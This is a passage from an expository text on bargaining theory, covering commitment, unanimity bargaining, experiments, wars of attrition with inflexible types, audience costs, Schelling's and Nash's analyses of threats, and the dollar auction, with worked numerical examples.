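Dutta got a different result when he let the cost take any value in between and had each player learn the costs with a small error. A greedy demand backfires because it makes the opponent more likely to stick, as it does when the costs are known. If both players face the same uncertain cost, disagreement disappears completely. When demands are incompatible, the player who asked for clearly less either gets his way or ends up in a deadlock, so each player wants to be the more modest one. If the two costs are independent, disagreement also disappears as long as high costs are common enough, but it can survive if costs are mostly low.

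This is a serious criticism of the model with a fixed *q*, which treats a demand for the whole prize as no harder to maintain than a demand for slightly more than half. The assumption suits Schelling's letter writers, since a signed letter binds its author whatever figure it contains. It suits political leaders less well, because their opponents can still weigh the size of the demand. However, Dutta's result depends on small errors in what the players learn about the costs, and he gives an example in which disagreement returns when they learn the costs exactly.

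Commitments can also be temporary. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, studied two players who take turns proposing a division. Before each proposal, each player can commit to accept no less than a certain share, and these commitments always hold for that round and then lapse. The players agree at once, and the responder does better than the proposer. The proposer will see the responder's commitment before making an offer, so he gains nothing by committing himself. The responder knows this and commits to the largest share that the proposer would give rather than wait for the next round. If a payoff loses a tenth of its value with each round of delay, the proposer gets about 0.47 of the total and the responder 0.53, the reverse of what they would get without commitments.

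No clash occurs because the players know who will propose and that every commitment will hold. When commitments last longer and decay at random, as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's work, they lead to a war of attrition instead.

### Three or more parties

*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) extends the two-sided model to groups that vote on how to divide a prize. In each round, every member can declare a minimum share, and each declaration binds with probability *q*. A randomly drawn member then proposes a division. If too few members accept it, the declarations lapse and a new round begins, with the prize worth less because of the delay.

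When every member has to agree, there is always an equilibrium in which all of them make demands so aggressive that a deal is possible only if at most one declaration binds. With three members, the chance of this in any round is

(1 − *q*)² × (1 + 2*q*).

The chance of a deal in each round falls from one half at *q* = 0.5 to less than 3 percent at *q* = 0.9, where a deal takes about 36 rounds on average. If the prize loses a tenth of its value with each round that ends without a deal, the three members together can expect about 91 percent of its original value at *q* = 0.5 and only 22 percent at *q* = 0.9.

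No member can gain by moderating its demand. When one other member's declaration is binding, a member can make room for a deal only by lowering its own demand to the value of waiting for the next round. It would give up its chance of a large share and get nothing in return.

There may also be a peaceful equilibrium, in which all three members demand a third and agree at once, but only if *q* is at least √(2/5), or about 0.63. When a member's declaration fails, that member will accept slightly less than a third to avoid delay, and the proposer keeps the difference. Another member can try to capture this surplus by raising its demand by the same amount. If its declaration binds, it gains the surplus with probability ⅔ × (1 − *q*²), when it is not the proposer and at least one other declaration has failed. It loses the same amount with probability *q*², when both other declarations hold and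 the deal fails. Raising the demand is therefore worthwhile whenever *q* is below about 0.63.

This temptation grows with the number of members, because someone's declaration is more likely to fail. By the same comparison, the threshold is about 0.92 for ten members and 0.97 for twenty-seven, the number of states in the European Union. An earlier version of the work, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, adds that unanimity does the most damage when there are many legislators and long gaps between sessions.

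Miettinen and Vanberg cite the World Trade Organization, which missed a deadline on patent rules in December 2002 because one member blocked consensus. They also cite the Turkish president's public statements when Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, which expert observers saw as an attempt to extract concessions from other members.

In their model, any rule short of unanimity removes the problem, even one that requires all but one member to agree. The proposer can then leave out whoever has demanded the most, so each member has a reason to demand slightly less than its rivals, until nobody commits to demanding more than waiting is worth. Agreement is immediate, though it can be very unequal. With three members, a simple majority and the same 10 percent loss from delay, the proposer takes 0.70, one other member gets 0.30 and the third gets nothing.

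This remedy doesn't help when there are only two parties. Neither can outvote the other or turn to someone who demands less, so both must agree to any deal.

### Commitment in the laboratory

Experiments on commitment suggest that people are less aggressive than most of these models imply. Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 students at the University of Jena in Germany play their 12-euro game, with 96 in each of its three versions: no commitment, commitment by the responder alone, and commitment by both sides at once. Each student played 16 rounds in the same role, with a new opponent each time, so they could learn how people in general behaved but could not build a reputation with anyone.

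No responder made the 10-euro commitment expected of a self-interested player, and the average was about 6.4 euros by the researchers' estimate. In the game without commitment, however, seven proposers tried to keep 10 euros or more, a total of 39 times. When only the responder could commit, commitments rose by about one cent per round, while proposers' demands in the game without commitment rose by about three cents.

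Commitment still raised responders' earnings. By the final rounds, they earned about 2.3 euros more when only they could commit than in the game without commitment, and about 2.4 euros more when both sides could. Proposers' final earnings in either version with commitment did not differ significantly from those in the game without it, though they earned about 0.38 euros more when both sides could commit than when only the responder could. The additional money came from fewer refusals, as agreement was 21 percentage points more likely when only the responder could commit and 26 points more likely when both could.

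When both sides could commit, they clashed in the early rounds and then learned to avoid it. By the end, almost all commitments on both sides were for 5 or 6 euros. According to the theory, proposers should not have committed at all, because they could wait to see the responder's commitment and adjust their offer to it. They demanded half anyway, which cost them little because responders did the same.

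These results are poor evidence against Crawford's explanation of why both sides commit. In his model, a bargainer makes an aggressive demand in the hope that the other side's commitment will fail, but Chlaß and Miettinen made every commitment certain to hold, so the participants in Jena could not hope for that.

Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which responders chose both a minimum acceptable offer and the price they would pay for backing down from it. Many chose a price too low to make the commitment credible, although proposers conceded more when it was credible. Proposers could commit too, but responders who knew this before choosing behaved no differently from those who did not, so the risk of a clash had no visible effect. In Jena, by contrast, the risk restrained responders, who committed to about 0.34 euros less when proposers could also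 commit.

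## Wars of attrition: what happens when neither side concedes

Two sides with incompatible demands can wait each other out instead of going to war. During a strike, for example, the union and the company both lose money every day, and each hopes the other will give in first. Such a war of attrition can waste everything the two sides are competing for, even when both are free to concede.

### Maynard Smith's waiting contest

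The simplest model of waiting comes from biology. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, studied animals that compete by displaying at each other. When stags lock antlers, the stronger one wins, but a display involves no physical contact, so the animal that carries on longer wins.

Suppose winning is worth 100. Each animal has a limit on how much time and energy it will spend before it leaves. The contest ends when the animal with the lower limit leaves, so both spend that lower amount. If the limits are 70 and 30, the winner gains 100 − 30 = 70 and the loser loses 30.

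No single limit can be stable in a population. If every animal left at 30, each would win half of its contests and average 50 − 30 = 20. An animal that held on until 31 would win every time and get 70, so limits would rise. But once all animals hold on past 50, their average payoff is negative, and an animal that leaves at once does better by getting 0.

Maynard Smith found that a random mix of limits is evolutionarily stable, which means that a small group playing something else cannot invade. If the prize is worth *v*, the limits *x* follow the distribution

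*p*(*x*) = (1/*v*) × e^(−*x*/*v*).

With this distribution, an opponent's chance of leaving in the next moment is the same however long it has stayed. Holding on for one more unit of cost gives an animal about a 1 in 100 chance of winning 100, so the expected gain equals the cost. The animal therefore cannot improve its expected result by leaving earlier or later.

Neither animal can expect to gain anything from the contest. Their limits average 100, but the contest ends at the lower of the two, which averages 50. Each animal wins the prize half the time, for an average gain of 50, and loses an average of 50 by waiting. Together they lose 100, the full value of the prize. In about one contest in seven, each animal loses more by waiting than the prize is worth.

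Maynard Smith admitted that it looks odd for contestants to gain nothing on average, because a population that used up all its food energy in contests over food would starve. He replied that the value of winning is the difference between winning and losing. For an item of food, that is the energy the loser must spend to find another. For two birds in an area too small for both, it is the difference between breeding there and breeding in the next best place. The contestants survive, but on average they do no better than if each had gone straight to the alternative.

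He wrote that rational beings would agree to toss a coin. Animals can achieve the same result if they can both see some difference between them, such as which one arrived first. Suppose that the first arrival always persists beyond 100 and the later one always leaves at once. This rule is stable, and so is its opposite, even if arriving first gives no advantage in a longer contest. Under either rule, an animal wins half of its contests and never has to wait, so it averages 50 instead of 0. Both rules require the animals to agree on who came first. Under the first rule, if each animal thinks it arrived first, both will persist.

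An animal also gains nothing by showing how long it intends to stay. Maynard Smith cited a study of Siamese fighting fish in which contests varied greatly in length, and the winner and loser behaved much alike until close to the end. In his model, an animal that has waited a long time knows no more about how much longer its opponent will stay than it did at the start. If some opponents will never leave, though, an animal can learn about its opponent by waiting.

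### Rational agents who imitate inflexible ones

In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Abreu and Gul brought inflexible opponents into bargaining theory. In their model, two agents divide a prize of 1, and each prefers to receive its share sooner. Each agent is either rational or inflexible and knows which it is, but the other side knows only the probability that it is inflexible.

A rational agent has a reason to pretend to be inflexible. If rational agents never did this, anyone who insisted on 0.6 would have to be inflexible, and a rational opponent would accept the remaining 0.4 at once. But then a rational agent could also get 0.6 just by insisting on it. So some rational agents will imitate the inflexible ones, and their opponents can't be sure which kind they are facing.

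A rational agent that has started imitating an inflexible one cannot switch to a compromise without losing. Abreu and Gul prove that if both sides can make offers frequently, an agent that reveals itself as rational concedes almost immediately to an opponent that may still be inflexible. Offering to split the prize equally reveals that an agent is rational just as surrendering does, so its only remaining choice is when to concede. This holds whatever the exact order and timing of the offers.

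Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on Abreu and Gul's model, derives the rate of concession in a few steps. Suppose that A and B both demand a share *d* of more than half, and that both discount the future at a rate *r* per year. A can concede now and take 1 − *d*. Waiting costs A *r*(1 − *d*) per year, because it delays that payoff. If B concedes first, A gets *d* instead of 1 − *d*, a gain of 2*d* − 1. If B concedes at a rate *λ* per year, A is indifferent between waiting and conceding when

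*r*(1 − *d*) = *λ*(2*d* − 1), or *λ* = *r*(1 − *d*) / (2*d* − 1).

In equilibrium, each side concedes at the rate that makes waiting and giving in equally good for the other. If B conceded more often than this, A would do better to keep waiting, and if B conceded less often, A would do better to give in at once.

Suppose both sides demand 0.6 of the prize, the discount rate is 5 percent a year, and each side has a 10 percent chance of being inflexible. A would get 0.4 by conceding, so it loses 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 for each year it waits. If B concedes first, A gets 0.6 instead, a gain of 0.2. A is therefore indifferent between waiting and conceding when B concedes at a rate of 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1 a year, and the same rate applies to A. At these rates, half of all contests end within three and a half years.

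Only rational agents ever concede, so each year of waiting makes it more likely that the other side is inflexible. The chance rises from 10 percent at the start to 27 percent after ten years and 74 percent after twenty. It reaches 100 percent when every rational agent would have conceded. If *z* is the initial chance that an agent is inflexible, this happens after

*T* = −ln(*z*) / *λ*

years, which is about 23 years here. Beyond that point, only inflexible agents remain, and they never agree. The probability that both sides are inflexible is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent.

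A rational agent can expect 0.4 from the contest. It is willing to concede at the outset, which would give it 0.4, so waiting cannot be worth more than that. An immediate equal split would have given each agent 0.5. On average, the contest destroys about 0.20 of the prize, with 0.19 lost to delay before an agreement and only 0.01 to permanent deadlock.

The table repeats the calculation for greedier demands and for a population in which inflexible agents are common. An inflexible agent's payoff comes entirely from opponents that concede to it.

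| Each side demands | Chance that each is inflexible | Concession rate per year | Years until only inflexible agents remain | Chance of permanent deadlock | Expected payoff, rational agent | Expected payoff, inflexible agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% | 0.1 | 23 | 1% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.00625 | 368 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 0.1 | 1.05 | 81% | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.00625 | 17 | 81% | 0.10 | 0.06 |

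When both sides demand 0.9, a rational agent gets only 0.1 by conceding, so it loses little by waiting and gains 0.8 if the other side gives in. The other side must therefore concede very rarely to keep the agent indifferent between waiting and conceding, and half of all contests last more than 55 years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a prize won after 55 years is worth about 6 percent of a prize won today. The chance of permanent deadlock is still 1 percent, but agreement comes so late that most of the prize's value is lost.

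When 90 percent of agents are inflexible and both sides demand 0.6, the rational ones have all conceded after about a year. In 81 percent of contests, both sides are inflexible and neither ever concedes. A rational agent still expects 0.4, because it can always concede, while an inflexible agent expects 0.06.

In the first years, nobody can tell an imitator from a truly inflexible agent, since both make the same demand and refuse the same offers. If waiting becomes more painful and the discount rate doubles to 10 percent, imitators who demand 0.6 concede twice as fast, and all of them have given in after 11.5 years instead of 23, but two truly inflexible agents never concede at either rate. The chance that two such agents meet is *z*², regardless of the discount rate or the size of their demands. A mediator who has seen many disputes end after enough hardship has mostly been watching imitators,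 so this experience is a poor guide to a dispute between two agents that cannot concede.

### When inflexible agents are rare

Abreu and Gul also show that delay and waste disappear as the chance of inflexibility goes to zero, if agents can choose among several demands to imitate. Each then gains by asking for slightly less than the other. In the worked example, agents can imitate only one demand, so waste remains and a rational agent expects 0.4 however small *z* is.

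Suppose that A still demands 0.6 but B demands 0.55, so the demands exceed the prize by 0.15. By the same reasoning as before, A must concede at a rate of 0.133 a year and B at 0.15. If neither conceded at the start, every rational B would have given in after about 15 years, but every rational A only after about 17. This can't be an equilibrium, because a rational A would concede immediately once it was certain that B was inflexible, and a rational B would therefore stop conceding just before that moment to profit from it. Rational agents on both sides must therefore finish conceding at the same time, which requires A, the greedier side, to concede at the start with some probability.

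With *z* at 10 percent, A concedes immediately with probability 0.23. B's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.43, and A's rises to 0.45. If only one agent in a million is inflexible, the probability that A concedes immediately is almost 0.8, and it approaches 1 as inflexible agents become rarer. Modest demands were also an advantage in Dutta's model, where the penalties for backing down are uncertain.

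If agents can imitate a wide enough range of demands, they share the prize according to how they compete to make the more modest demand. In the limit, their shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates, so an agent with a rate of 5 percent gets two thirds against an opponent with a rate of 10 percent. Two equally patient agents each get half, without delay.

The result is reassuring only for populations with almost no inflexible agents. Abreu and Gul emphasised this case because a tiny initial suspicion that an opponent is inflexible can grow large as the opponent keeps refusing to concede. They added that many of their results don't depend on how common inflexible agents are.

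### Inflexible agents who choose their demand

The inflexible agents in Abreu and Gul's model have no choices to make, but people who know they won't be able to back down may be more careful about what they ask for. Sanktjohanser (2025), in *Optimally Stubborn*, gives the example of Theresa May, the British prime minister, who publicly set red lines for the Brexit negotiations, such as leaving the European Union's single market. A leader usually knows better than her foreign counterparts how badly a retreat would hurt her at home.

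In Sanktjohanser's model, two equally patient players announce their demands at the same time. A stubborn player can choose any demand but can never concede afterwards, while a rational player can concede at any time. If the demands are incompatible, a war of attrition follows, as in Abreu and Gul's model.

An aggressive demand is riskier for a stubborn player than for a rational one, because a rational player who meets a stubborn opponent can still accept its terms, while a stubborn player gets nothing. In some equilibria, stubborn players therefore ask for less. Suppose half of all players are stubborn. In one equilibrium, they demand a third and rational players demand four fifths. Two stubborn players agree at once and get half each on average. A rational player who meets a stubborn one concedes immediately and takes two thirds. Only two rational players wait each other out, and each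 of them expects just one fifth. Overall, a rational player expects 0.43 and a stubborn player 0.42. A long delay in this equilibrium is evidence that both sides are rational, whereas in Abreu and Gul's model it is evidence that they are stubborn.

In other equilibria, rational and stubborn players make the same demands. If 10 percent of players are stubborn, for example, everyone may choose at random between demanding a third and demanding four fifths. Rational players choose the higher demand about 62 percent of the time and stubborn players about 77 percent. A rational player expects a payoff of 0.371 and a stubborn one 0.362. The payoffs are so close because a war of attrition between two demands of four fifths lasts so long that a stubborn player loses little by being unable to concede at the end. The table above shows the same effect for demands of 0.9.

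When stubborn players are rare, Sanktjohanser finds symmetric equilibria in which each player's expected payoff is anything from almost nothing to half the prize, so Abreu and Gul's efficient outcome is only one of many possibilities. This result depends on players treating an unexpectedly high demand as a sign of a rational opponent and refusing to concede to it. If they always had to allow some chance that the demand came from a stubborn player, there would be only one symmetric equilibrium in which rational and stubborn players make the same demands, and everyone would demand half.

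When stubborn players are common, equilibria of this kind can no longer involve moderate waste. If 90 percent are stubborn, the mixture of a third and four fifths is no longer an equilibrium, because a stubborn player would rather demand one fifth and guarantee a deal than risk a permanent deadlock. As the share of stubborn players approaches 100 percent, only two outcomes remain: either everyone demands half and agrees at once, or stubborn players demand the whole prize, delay becomes extremely long and all payoffs fall towards zero.

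The students in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment learned to commit to about half and ended up close to the efficient outcome. Sanktjohanser's result shows that demands of half are stable once everyone expects them, but it does not guarantee a nearly efficient outcome, because two stubborn players who expect different divisions can still make incompatible demands, as in the Nash demand game. Agents that cannot choose their demand at all still face the odds shown in the table, with an 81 percent chance of permanent deadlock when 90 percent of them are inflexible.

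### Commitments that wear off, and commitments that harden

Waiting can also end because a commitment fails by itself, as in the model by Ellingsen and Miettinen. Suppose that each of two negotiators' commitments fails at a rate of 0.2 a year. The combined rate is 0.4, so the average wait for the first failure is two and a half years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, this delay reduces the prize's value by about 11 percent. The deadlock eventually ends because nobody in this model is permanently inflexible. The larger share goes on average to the negotiator who is more patient, more firmly committed and less averse to risk.

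Political commitments can also become firmer with time. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, describes an international crisis as a war of attrition in which leaders decide at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate further. A leader who backs down faces audience costs, Fearon's term for the penalty that people at home impose for a public retreat. This penalty grows as the confrontation goes on.

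The two states from the earlier example, with their demands of 0.70 and 0.45, show how this can trap both sides. Suppose both governments can still back down. Each then prefers retreat to war by 0.05. If every month of public confrontation makes retreat worse by 0.01 for each of them, after more than five months both will prefer war. Both were rational and waited in the hope that the other would yield, but waiting has made them as unable to concede as two agents that were inflexible from the start.

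In Abreu and Gul's model, by contrast, waiting only reveals who was already inflexible. Audience costs are also useful, because they give a leader who intends to back down a reason to do so early, before the penalty for retreating grows. Fearon argues that this helps leaders learn whether an adversary would prefer war to a settlement. In his model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and once a crisis has begun, the visible balance of military strength has no direct effect on which side backs down.

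Later researchers have disputed how often leaders really face such costs, and whether democracies are better at creating them than autocracies. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) points out that a country may be willing to back down and suffer a large audience cost today only if it expects the resulting peace to last. Retreat is less attractive if it expects another crisis soon.

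A war of attrition can also take place during an actual war. Ramos-Mercado's *Reasons for Peace* models two combatants who bargain while they fight and who may hold inflexible demands out of vengeance or ethnic hatred. The weaker side may concede at the outset to avoid the conflict. Otherwise, each side waits for the other to give in until occasional news arrives from the battlefield. Then either one side concedes immediately or the waiting begins again. Waiting while fighting is more destructive than waiting during a strike or a display, because fighting can destroy both the prize and the channels the two sides use to exchange offers.

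### Experiments and field data

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory to see whether people imitate inflexible opponents. Each pair of participants played one round of the Nash demand game. If their demands were incompatible, they entered a war of attrition in which they repeatedly chose between insisting on their claim and giving in. In some versions, the experimenters added computer players that never gave in. *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) reports that people made high demands much more often when such computer players were present, which suggests that they understood the value of a reputation for stubbornness. But some opened with a claim of only a third, which Embrey and his co-authors interpreted as a wish to avoid conflict.

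Heggedal and colleagues tested whether bargainers would stop imitating inflexible agents if there were an outside option, a payoff that a bargainer can take by walking away. The economists Compte and Jehiel had argued in 2002 that if this payoff is better than an inflexible opponent's terms, a rational agent will walk away instead of conceding. Nobody then gains by imitating an inflexible agent, because it no longer wins concessions.

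In the experiment, 392 students in Oslo and Copenhagen played 2,180 games. Two players took turns proposing how to divide a prize that shrank by 10 percent after every round. In some versions, all participants knew they had a 25 percent chance of facing a robot that demanded 70 percent and never accepted less. In some versions, a player could also end the game by walking away, which gave each side a third of the prize, slightly more than the 30 percent a robot would leave.

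Heggedal and colleagues left out each participant's first three games to allow for learning. With robots but no outside option, people asked for 70 percent of the prize in 45 percent of their opening demands. With both robots and the option, they did so in 13 percent. Games between two people lasted 1.6 extra rounds on average without the option and 0.3 with it.

The outside option removed the delay but did not save a significant amount of money. With robots in the population, bargainers who could walk away still lost about 11 percent of the prize. Walking away caused more than 80 percent of that loss, because a third of the remaining prize disappeared each time a player did it. The option gave people a quick way to punish greed at their own expense, and some even walked away from offers of more than a third, which a purely self-interested person would never do. Heggedal and colleagues attribute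 this to a dislike of unequal terms.

Imitation also required a shared idea of what inflexible people demand. In the versions without robots, 11 percent of opening demands exceeded two thirds when players could not walk away, and 10 percent did when they could. There was therefore no imitation for the option of walking away to deter, although in Abreu and Gul's model rational players copy whatever stubborn people they believe are present. Heggedal and colleagues suspect that, without robots as an example, the participants never formed a common belief about which stubborn demand to copy, but they did not measure beliefs directly. In a further version with robots, players learned after each game whether they had faced a person or a robot. The frequency of demands for 70 percent changed by less than one percentage point, so fear of exposure does not seem to have restrained imitators.

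Heggedal and colleagues estimate that 10 to 13 percent of participants were obstinate by nature, based on the versions of the game in which imitation was absent or made no sense. If that share held for both sides of a dispute, two such people would meet in 1 to 2 percent of cases. But the estimate rests on opening demands, and an aggressive opening is weaker evidence of obstinacy than a refusal ever to concede. In the version with neither robots nor an outside option, only half of those who opened by demanding more than two thirds did so again when the game reached the third round.

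Real negotiations seem to end in deadlock more often than models with very few inflexible agents predict. Sanktjohanser cites a 2020 study by Backus et al. of eBay's Best Offer platform, where buyers and sellers exchange offers on a listed item. A significant share of these negotiations ended without a deal after a delay. Abreu and Gul's model predicts little delay and almost no permanent disagreement in the limiting case where almost everyone is rational. Sanktjohanser argues that a high share of stubborn bargainers fits the pattern better.

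The eBay evidence doesn't show that stubbornness caused the failed sales. A buyer may have valued the item at less than the seller's lowest acceptable price, leaving no prize to divide, or may have found a better offer elsewhere. Sanktjohanser also suggests that stubborn employers may explain why longer strikes go together with lower wage settlements, as Card found in a 1990 study. But an employer with little money to spare would also hold out for a long time and then pay low wages. A laboratory experimenter knows which players are robots and how much there is to divide, but an outside observer of a failed sale or a long strike usually doesn't know how flexible the parties were or whether a deal was possible.

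## Threats that are carried out and losses larger than the prize

In Schelling's example of the failed house sale, the buyer and seller lose the $4,000 they could have shared, but the seller still owns a house worth $16,000 to him. Suppose the seller had also bound himself to burn the house down if the buyer refused to pay $19,000. If the buyer still refused, the fire would destroy a house worth $20,000 to the buyer, five times the $4,000 they were bargaining over.

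A demand is what a party will accept, and a threat is what it will do if the other side refuses. If the parties deadlock over demands, they lose at most the prize, plus whatever they lose by waiting. Carrying out a threat can also destroy things that were never part of the bargain.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) distinguished threats of this kind from warnings. A state that says it will fight if attacked is telling others what it would want to do anyway. A driver who threatens to ram any car that doesn't give way would not want to do so, either before the other driver refuses or after. He has a reason to bind himself to the threat only because he won't have to carry it out if it works.

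For the same reason, a threatener has little reason to keep the threat small. Schelling wrote that a threat is "too large" only if its size makes it hard to believe. A threat can also work when carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, as when a driver threatens to smash an old car with a new one. He quoted a history of India on the Bhats and Charans, bards who guaranteed treasure shipments and agreements by threatening to wound or kill themselves if anyone interfered. Most people gave way because they feared being responsible for a bard's death.

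A threat is also more complicated than a demand. Someone who commits to a demand fixes his own choice, which amounts to moving first, while a threatener commits to a rule of acting if the target refuses and holding back if the target yields. Schelling pointed out that the commitment to hold back can matter as much as the commitment to act, because a target who expects the harm either way has no reason to yield.

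### Nash's model of chosen threats

In Nash's 1953 paper, the source of the demand game, the players also choose their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe his model as having two stages. Each player first chooses a threat, and the two threats together determine the disagreement outcome. The players then bargain and agree on the deal that maximises the product of their gains over that outcome.

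If the players can pay each other, this rule divides the gains from agreement equally. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, credit the mathematician Lloyd Shapley with a simple way to calculate the result:

A's payoff = ½ × (total available + A's disagreement payoff − B's disagreement payoff).

Suppose two players have 100 to divide, and both get 0 if they disagree without threats. Each then receives 50. If A can threaten an act that would make A lose 20 and B lose 50, A's payoff rises to ½ × (100 − 20 + 50) = 65, and B's falls to 35. If B can also threaten an act that would make B lose 10 and A lose 30, carrying out both threats would leave A with −50 and B with −60, so they settle at 55 for A and 45 for B.

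The two disagreement payoffs affect the deal only through the difference between them. If the threats were much worse and would leave A with −1,050 and B with −1,060, the players would still settle at 55 for A and 45 for B. A threat gets the player who makes it a better deal if carrying it out would hurt the opponent more than that player, however much it would destroy in total.

Kohlberg and Neyman extend the idea to larger groups. If very many people can produce something only with a regulator's approval, the regulator's power to refuse is worth a quarter of the total output under their formula. This value falls if refusing also harms the regulator. If an unjustified refusal brought an expected punishment equal to half the lost output, the power would be worth only about 6 percent of the total.

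Nobody carries out a threat in Nash's model, because Nash assumed that the players can discuss the situation and make an enforceable agreement, and that they know each other's threats and payoffs before they bargain. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, adds that the players are bound to carry out their threats if they fail to agree, although in principle each could choose whether to bind itself.

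However, the players are not bound to any particular demand. Schelling noted that Nash's threatener insists only on reaching some efficient agreement, and that each player can avoid carrying out its threat by accepting a deal. The threats change what counts as a fair division, but the players can still respond to each other when they divide the prize. Nash's result therefore does not cover a threatener who will act unless given one specific concession, or a target who will never make it.

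Abreu and Pearce studied players who may be inflexible and can harm each other while they bargain. A rational player can imitate an inflexible one that always demands the share Nash's model would give it and keeps carrying out Nash's recommended threat until the other side concedes. When inflexible players are extremely rare, this strategy guarantees a rational player almost exactly that share.

Two truly inflexible players would harm each other indefinitely. If each loses 10 a year from the other's actions, and a payoff next year is worth 0.9 of the same payoff now, each loses the equivalent of 100 now in addition to its share of the prize. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) argues that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in such continuing relationships than in Nash's original model, where a player has to carry out a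 threat after bargaining is over.

### When both sides are bound

A threat is carried out when the threatener has bound itself to act, the target has bound itself not to yield, and neither learned of the other's commitment in time to avoid making its own. Schelling thought this more likely when commitments become firm through a series of actions and the evidence for them arrives slowly or by hearsay. He added that the danger that both sides will commit at the same moment can discourage people from committing. But each side may still try to commit if it expects the other's commitment to fail, as in Crawford's model.

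In a population where agents meet at random and cannot recognise each other's commitments, the expected loss per encounter is

*t* × *r* × *H*,

where *t* is the share of potential threateners that are bound to a threat, *r* is the share of targets that are bound to refuse, and *H* is the harm to both sides together.

Suppose that A and B would normally divide 100 equally. A instead binds itself to a threat that if B does not accept 10 and leave A 90, A will do something that leaves A 200 worse off and B 800 worse off than the equal division. A responsive B yields, because losing 40 is better than losing 800. If B is bound to refuse, A carries out the threat and they lose 1,000 in total, ten times the prize.

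If 20 percent of potential threateners are bound to such a threat and 10 percent of targets are bound to refuse, A carries out the threat in 2 percent of encounters. If the threat does 1,000 of harm, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20 per encounter. If those encounters instead ended in a deadlock that wasted the whole prize, the expected loss would be only 2. If the threat did 10,000 of harm, the expected loss would be 200 per encounter, twice the prize, even though A would still carry out the threat in only 2 percent of encounters.

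A self-interested A may find this risk acceptable. If 10 percent of targets refuse, A has a 90 percent chance of gaining 40 and a 10 percent chance of losing 200, for an average gain of 16. B loses 116 on average. Each threat that benefits A therefore destroys an average of 100, as much as the whole prize.

In this example, A gains on average by threatening as long as fewer than one target in six is bound to refuse. The harm to B matters to A only because it makes a responsive B more eager to yield. If carrying out the threat hurt B ten times as much but hurt A the same amount, A would find it just as attractive. Schelling observed that a threat that may fail is sometimes worth making only for the party that would lose less by carrying it out.

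### Does a reputation for never yielding prevent threats?

One might object that a self-interested A would not threaten B if A knew that B was bound to refuse, because A could only lose 200 by doing so. Schelling agreed that obstinacy can be an excellent defence. He thought that genuine obstinacy or ignorance might work better than pretending, because it is more convincing.

B's obstinacy protects it only if A learns of it before committing to the threat. Schelling wrote that it "does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" when a messenger arrives with a committed threat. If B proves its obstinacy only after that, it ensures that A will carry out the threat. B also can't rely on announcing that it never yields, because a B that does yield to threats would say the same to avoid being threatened.

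Recognising some of the refusers can even make matters worse. Suppose that 30 percent of targets are bound to refuse. If A can't tell which ones they are, it expects to lose 32 by threatening a target, so it threatens no one. If A can instead recognise four out of five refusers in advance, only about 8 percent of the remaining targets are bound to refuse, and A expects to gain about 21 by threatening one of them. It therefore threatens all of them, and 6 percent of all encounters end in a carried-out threat. Each carried-out threat does 1,000 of harm, so the average loss rises from 0 to 60 per encounter. If A could recognise every refuser in time, the loss would be 0 again.

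A threatener that will meet many other targets may also have a reason to threaten one it knows will refuse. Schelling noted that carrying out a threat now can make later threats more credible, so the threatener may accept the loss to gain that credibility. A threatener that is inflexible by nature would make the threat even if it knew that B would refuse.

Once a threat has failed to deter its target, both sides have an interest in undoing the threatener's commitment before it acts. But Schelling warned that they may still be unable to cooperate, because different ways of undoing the threat lead to different outcomes. For example, the threatener would like a way out that preserves its reputation, while the target may want the threat publicly withdrawn. If the threat is irrevocable, negotiation cannot prevent it from being carried out.

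### Escalation in the dollar auction

Losses can also exceed the prize when nobody has made a threat or a prior commitment. Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, described an auction in which bids rise by five cents and the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the losing bidder also pays. *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (Conversable Economist, 2011) gives an example in which A has bid 95 cents and B has bid a dollar. A loses 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents if a bid of $1.05 wins. B then faces the same kind of choice, so bidding can continue above a dollar.

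He conjectured that rational players would pay more for the dollar than it is worth. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) analyses the game under its original rules and finds no equilibrium in which the auctioneer can expect to collect more than a dollar.

In one possible fight between two bidders for a dollar, whoever is behind raises with a probability of 90 percent. Raising takes him from 5 cents below the leading bid to 5 cents above it, which adds 10 cents to what he must pay. It also gives him a 10 percent chance that the other bidder will stop and leave him the dollar, and that chance is worth 10 cents. If the other bidder raises instead, he is again 5 cents behind, with nothing to gain on average from continuing. Raising and stopping are therefore equally good for him. Once such a fight has started, the winning bid exceeds a dollar about one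 time in seven.

In another, peaceful equilibrium, someone bids 5 cents and everyone else stays out because they expect a costly fight if they enter. With two bidders, there are equilibria in which the second bidder enters with any probability between 0 and 95 percent. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that people may overbid because they fail to coordinate on one of the many equilibria, and not necessarily out of spite or a reluctance to write off past spending. But if auctioneers regularly make a profit, the bidders can't all be playing the same one of these equilibria. They must be misjudging each other, or the psychological explanations must be at least partly right.

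Escalation disappears if each bidder knows exactly how much the other can spend. In *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, O'Neill (1986) worked out how rational players would bid when each has a fixed budget. He assumed that they cannot collude or make threats, and that they bid only when bidding is strictly better than stopping.

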